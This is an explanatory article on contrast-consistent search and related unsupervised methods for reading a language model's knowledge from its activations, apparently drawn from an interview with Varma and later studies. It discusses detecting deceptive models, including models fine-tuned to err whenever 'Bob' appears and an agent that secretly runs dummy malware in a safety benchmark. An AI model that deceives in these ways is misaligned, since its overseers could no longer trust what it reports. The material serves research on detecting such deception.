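| positive | Banana | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 1 |

The output is 1 when either the text ends with "Banana" or its label is "negative", but not both. This is called an exclusive-or (XOR).

A linear probe can't compute an XOR from the two features alone. Suppose its score is c, plus u if the last word is "Banana", plus v if the label is "negative", and that a score above zero counts as 1. For the first and last rows of the table, u + c and v + c must be positive, so their sum, u + v + 2c, must be positive. For the middle rows, u + v + c and c must be negative, so the same sum must be negative. It can't be both, so the model's activations must already contain the XOR as a separate feature. Subtracting the average activation of the "positive" and "negative" groups from each doesn't remove this feature, because the XOR is 1 equally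 often in both groups.

Filan asked why a language model would represent such an odd combination. Varma, following his co-author Shah, finds it less strange if one thinks of features as entangled. Even without any distraction, CCS relies on a combination of this kind, because a completed statement is true when its label matches the review. It makes sense for a model to compute something from a statement and the verdict that follows it, and the model may also combine the verdict with a nearby "Banana". Shah added that a network with separate directions for two features and their XOR can compute any yes/no function of the two as a weighted sum, which could be useful in later layers. More normalisation isn't an easy fix, because removing such combinations could remove truth too.

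Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought Shah was wrong and set out to show it. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks took statements about where cities are, negated half of the statements, and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" appears in a sentence is of no obvious use to a model, but a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could detect this almost perfectly, and Marks conceded the point.

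The effect may not occur in every model. One reader who tried a similar test on another model reached only 75% accuracy. A probe can get that without any XOR feature by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. Another reader suggested that XORs are a by-product of features competing for the same parts of the network. Each feature then looks slightly different when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference.

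Filan pointed out that if computation entangles features in general, a network with random weights should do it too. Varma found this plausible but hadn't tried it. Marks had run a similar test by shuffling the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, and the probe then did no better than the 75% baseline. This suggests the entanglement comes from training, though a reader who ran a toy simulation found XORs in random networks when the input repeated each feature many times.

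Marks's result helps explain how a "Banana" probe is possible, but not why CCS would choose it. The XOR was a weak feature in Marks's data, visible only after several stronger ones, whereas the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" dominated Chinchilla's activations. Varma offered only one explanation for this, suggesting that strange words disrupt the model.

### Why CCS follows the most prominent feature

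The fifth experiment compared CCS's answers with those of PCA, which has no term for consistency. The two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. (Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions.) This is only weak evidence that the methods are alike, because any two methods that read the same activations will probably get many of the same questions wrong. But it supports an argument Scott Emmons had made earlier in 2023, that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from its special loss. In the original experiments, PCA on the same pairs had been about 97% as accurate as CCS.

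Filan raised another part of Emmons's argument in the interview. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores of the two copies along some direction. Both average zero once the group averages have been subtracted, so

variance of (s⁺ − s⁻) = average of (s⁺)² + average of (s⁻)² − 2 × average of (s⁺ × s⁻)

PCA finds the direction that maximises this. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore rewards much the same things as CCS, which Varma found plausible. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* treats the similar behaviour of two methods with such different motivations as a sign that future methods may behave similarly too. That inference is weaker if the two methods have nearly the same goal.

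Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss separately. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS is 87 to 100% accurate. Probes trained with the confidence term alone averaged 81 to 100% accuracy, while those trained with the consistency term alone averaged 60 to 70%. A probe needs a direction along which the activations are spread far apart to give confident outputs, so the confidence term favours the directions of greatest variation. This gives a mechanism for what Varma and his co-authors observed. CCS finds truth when truth is among the most prominent differences between the copies, and otherwise it's likely to find something else.

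Fabien Roger had already shown in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) that CCS doesn't find a unique truth direction. He trained a series of CCS probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the first 20 were nearly equally accurate. Untrained random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because a probe's answers are all flipped if it scores below 50%. CCS probes could also be accurate without being consistent. On new examples, their CCS loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that always outputs 0.4, although their answers were still mostly right.

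Roger also found a single direction that contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use. It runs from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones, though Varma remembered it as the product of a supervised probe. When Roger removed this direction, both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance. Removing only the direction CCS had found barely changed accuracy, which went from 92% to 91% for UnifiedQA.

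Some of Roger's results favour CCS. One probe trained on several datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS was finding something the datasets had in common. Collin Burns, replying to the post, argued that the 20 probes need not represent 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many planes will divide them in the same way. Burns also noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth.

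CCS may depend so much on the random seed because many directions give a low loss. Varma thinks training gets stuck in whichever low-loss solution is near its starting point, and that solution may track the truth, the distraction or neither. He and his colleagues tried to work out what the probes that tracked neither were detecting, but couldn't.

Burns and colleagues trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas the 2023 paper reports results for every seed. Varma recalled that in the "Banana" experiment, the probes with the lowest loss were the ones that had found the distraction. If so, selecting by loss would have made the results worse instead of removing the bad probes.

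Schouten and Bloem trace the variation between seeds to datasets in which the two copies differ in more than one way. One of these is COPA, a dataset Burns and colleagues also used, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59% on it and reached 68% at best. The strongest difference between the copies was whether the chosen option described something good or something bad, such as guests who were gracious or guests who went hungry. The second strongest difference predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. The distinction between good and bad was already in the dataset, which makes it harder to dismiss the "Banana" and Alice results as products of artificial prompts.

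## Whether a model's knowledge can be identified without labels

Filan liked the strategy behind CCS, which is to write down conditions that beliefs must meet and train a probe to meet them. He never expected CCS itself to solve ELK, but he promoted the strategy so persistently that Emmons wrote his critique partly in response. CCS uses only one condition, that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Filan suggested adding others, such as requiring B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. With enough conditions, perhaps only the model's own beliefs would meet them all.

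A condition about implication would rule out the crudest failures. A probe whose answers follow coin tosses will eventually call "Cats are mammals" true and "Cats are animals" false, and the condition would penalise that. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* accepts that better conditions could get rid of distractors like "Banana" and "Shed". Varma objects that other features can be just as coherent as the model's own beliefs.

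### Other agents' beliefs fit too

Varma gives the example of a passage that makes claims Republicans tend to endorse and Democrats don't. A model will predict the rest of the passage better if it represents what a Republican believes. If the passage then reaches a false claim that Republicans would endorse, the model's activations may represent both whether the claim is true and whether a Republican would believe it. Varma sees no clear reason why the representation of truth should be more prominent.

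Adding conditions doesn't help if the other agent is coherent. In the ELK problem, for instance, someone has tampered with a security camera, and the model represents both what happened and what the deceived owner believes. The probabilities might look like this:

| Statement | Model's belief | Owner's belief |
|---|---|---|
| A thief tampered with the camera | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| No thief tampered with the camera | 0.10 | 0.98 |
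| Someone tampered with the camera | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Nobody tampered with the camera | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In both columns, the probabilities of opposite statements add up to 1, and "someone" is at least as probable as "a thief". Both columns therefore satisfy any condition that only requires the probabilities to be consistent with each other. Varma expects the problem to get worse as models become more powerful, because a stronger model simulates more agents whose beliefs matter for its predictions.

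These agents needn't be human. Farquhar and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence would probably have a very good model of an aligned one. The misaligned one might also represent a version of itself that is wrong about exactly the statement the probe is testing, since imagining that you are mistaken is an important way to reason. Filan called this "a pretty nice impossibility proof", provided the model represents both sets of beliefs.

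There is little evidence so far that models do this in a form a probe can find. The probes in the Alice experiment may only have matched words, and the attempt to find mistaken political beliefs failed. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligence would have mostly coherent probabilities, because calculating them takes too much computation. If they are right, strict conditions could also reject the model's own beliefs.

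### Are there only a few candidates?

Burns had expected CCS to face rival features, but not many. A model might consistently represent what is true and what a human would say, but probably not what Bill Gates in particular would say, unless the prompt called for it. Researchers could then list all the truth-like features and pick the right one. Burns guessed that this would take one to three more bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. Researchers could, for example, ask questions that no human can answer. The feature for human opinion should then be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should show high confidence.

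Varma and his co-authors disagree that the list would be short. Language models can represent many features, and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people are useful for predicting internet text. They add that some features may appear only with particular prompts, so the list might not include the model's own knowledge. Burns's test also wouldn't exclude a simulated expert who is as confident as the model. But they admit they have no solid evidence against Burns's view.

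Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, thought the answer depends on how simply a model represents truth. If a linear probe can read truth from the model, then truth is much simpler than an answer calculated to look true, and such alternatives should be easy to exclude. He thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level.

In a poll of themselves, Varma and four of his five co-authors were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency methods in general. They had started out enthusiastic, hoping to detect deception by comparing a model's output with what CCS finds. After the experiments, they returned to their earlier view that a full solution to ELK is between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", while partial solutions are hard but possible.

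### Looking for differences in structure

Varma suggested another approach, which is to look at how a model represents truth instead of whether its probabilities are consistent. If models always represented their own beliefs linearly and never did so for other agents' beliefs, a linear probe could find only the former. He knew of no such rule, but mentioned two ideas from the ELK report:

- A model may work out what is true before it simulates what someone believes. Features in earlier layers would then be more likely to be the truth.
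- It takes less computation to work out the truth than to work out the truth and then what an agent will think. A search that favours shorter circuits might therefore find the truth.

In a short talk on *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Varma proposed using mechanistic interpretability to look for such differences. Farquhar and colleagues had tried and failed to think of a property that only an agent's own knowledge has. They say they would substantially change their minds about unsupervised methods if they saw evidence of a difference in encoding, a loss function whose logic gives strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge, or an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found.

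Varma also wanted better test beds, meaning models that researchers know have knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. Without them, he said, researchers can easily fool themselves about how well a method works. Other researchers had already built some by fine-tuning language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Such a model will agree with Bob that 2 + 2 = 5. Simple probes could still read the correct answer from its activations, even on harder problems than those the probes were trained on.

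The middle layers contained the correct answer in a form that didn't depend on whose name was in the prompt. This fits the idea that a model computes the true answer before it computes its output. But the researchers had added the errors by fine-tuning a model that could already do the task. A model that learned to deceive during its main training might store knowledge differently.

Varma doubts that linear probes will keep working as models become superhuman. One reason to expect linear features is that a model has to turn them into words easily. A concept with no short description in human language will never determine the next word, so the model need not store it in an easily readable form. Filan's example was a claim whose truth depends on a successor to the theory of relativity that no human has thought of. More complicated probes could read more complicated features, but Filan pointed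 out that the results might then reflect what the probe has learned instead of the model's knowledge.

Varma's next project is on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list with only a few active entries, each of which should match a concept. He was excited by interpretability researcher Chris Olah's suggestion that, if these tools work, interpretability might become mostly an engineering problem. Earlier methods required a lot of human effort for each circuit, and Varma saw sparse autoencoders as a more direct way to apply interpretability to the largest models. Filan thought a lot of science remained, including showing that the concepts are interpretable, that the network uses them, and that they don't merely reflect the data used to train the autoencoder. Varma agreed, but still thought it was clearer than before how to get to large models.

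### Using labels where they exist

Varma was more optimistic about combining consistency conditions with some labels, an approach he credits to Christiano. Researchers would label the cases where they know the answer and train a probe on both the labels and the conditions. Whenever they caught the probe making a mistake, they would try to get better labels for that kind of case. The probe would then rarely have to generalise far beyond its training data. Varma expected this to work quite well up to a point, but to become less reliable once models use concepts that humans don't have.

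A 2025 method goes the other way and uses no labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, ask a model to label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Their score for this, which they call mutual predictability, is

sum over all examples of log P(this label | this example, all the other labelled examples)

where P is the probability the model gives. A label with a probability of 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.69, so the score is highest when all the labels seem to follow the same rule. A second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The algorithm changes labels one at a time in search of a better score, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

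This worked much better than CCS had. On maths, common misconceptions and helpfulness, models trained on these labels matched models trained on the datasets' own labels and beat models trained on crowdsourced labels. The researchers also trained a chat assistant this way, starting from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An automated judge preferred it to a version trained with human supervision in 60% of comparisons.

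Varma's objection still applies to this method, because labels that follow another agent's beliefs can predict each other just as well as true ones. Wen and colleagues also say that their method can't find a concept that isn't already prominent in the model. When a user prefers poems about the sun, for example, it does no better than chance at picking them. Their good results therefore show that truth and helpfulness were prominent enough for the method to find them in these datasets, which people could also have labeled.

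### Testing the methods on harder data

Most of these methods had done well on convenient datasets. In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of them on data with three problems that they expect in real use. Some other feature may be more prominent than truth, one answer may be far more common than the other, or some questions may have no answer that the model could know. They built these datasets:

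| Data | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of maths solutions | Choose the correct one | A professor's opinion, odd punctuation or a different tense favours one at random |
| Political statements | Judge whether they are factually correct | Their political leaning is unrelated to their accuracy |
| Comments from a news site | Judge whether they are sexually explicit | Toxicity is also present |
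| Single maths solutions | Rank correct above incorrect | The training data contain anywhere from 0 to 100% correct solutions |
| Sequences of computer commands | Rank safe above malicious | The training data are 50, 99 or 100% safe |
| Maths solutions and political opinions | Be confident only about the maths | The opinions have no correct answer |

They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Besides CCS and PCA, they tested "bootstrapped" prompting, which repeatedly shows a model examples labelled with its own earlier answers. This often produces labels about as accurate as those of Wen and colleagues, with much less compute. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, trained on the correct answers to the much easier task of comparing the sizes of numbers.

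Prominent distractors reduced every method's accuracy. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion about a maths answer. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the prompt had odd punctuation, and within 2 when its tense was changed. The researchers think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense.

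The methods did even worse on the more natural datasets. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When it asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. These results extend Varma's finding well beyond CCS and artificial words like "Banana". Even probes trained on correct answers to an easy task followed the wrong feature.

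An earlier remedy for distractors, proposed by Laurito and colleagues in 2024, was to sort contrast pairs into clusters and subtract the average activations within each cluster. Within a cluster that holds all the "Banana" pairs, the XOR of the last word and the label varies only with the label, so the subtraction removes the XOR. But this requires the clusters to match the distractor. On the maths problems with a professor's opinion, the method did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

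#### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

CCS and PCA did at least about as well when trained only on wrong maths solutions as on balanced data, but significantly worse when trained only on correct ones. The first result surprised the researchers, who had expected the second. In theory, both methods should do worse when one answer dominates. If every solution in the training data is wrong, every copy labelled "true" is a false statement, and vice versa. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference in wording.

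The computer commands are closer to a real safety problem. An AI agent had run each sequence of ten commands, either to do its assigned task or to download and run dummy malware while appearing to do that task. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing scores 0.5. When at least 99% of the training data were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model. Its training data didn't include any commands, so the balance of safe and malicious commands couldn't affect it. On the smaller model it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach there with balanced data.

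Even for these scores, a probe may have relied partly on style rather than malice, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues also attribute poor results on balanced data to prominent features such as answer length.

For the questions without answers, a good method should give correct maths solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. The researchers mixed the two kinds of question equally and measured how much of the variation in scores came from within the maths:

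relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores

If the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the opinion scores a variance of 1 around the same average, the total variance is 2.5 and the relative confidence is 2/2.5 = 80%. If both kinds of question have the same distribution of scores, the relative confidence is 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS mostly learned to distinguish maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal opinions as correct, so it found a coherent political view instead of the truth.

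#### How far ensembles and easy labels help

One of the two ways the researchers hoped to do better was ensembling, which combines many probes in case at least one tracks the truth. They used up to 256 random probes or PCA directions, adding them one at a time and reversing any whose predictions differed from the group's on most examples. This requires no labels, but most of the probes can still track the same wrong feature.

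The other hope was to combine unsupervised methods with labels from an easy task, much as Varma had suggested. In one version, they trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct answers for the easy task. In another, they weighted the probes in an ensemble by their success on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

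Both hopes helped only in some cases. On the political statements, only ensembles of PCA directions avoided following political leaning, but the same ensembles followed toxicity in the news comments. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* concludes that no technique performs reliably on all three problems. This only partly tests Varma's proposal, because the researchers used one fixed set of easy labels instead of collecting better ones whenever a probe failed.

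Such failures could also go unnoticed in real use. If someone uses an unsupervised method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that humans can't see, there are no correct answers to check it against. The researchers therefore recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the problems the methods are supposed to overcome. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, such as that of Wen and colleagues, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their knowledge. Filan had hoped for consistency conditions more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping, but the researchers didn't try any.
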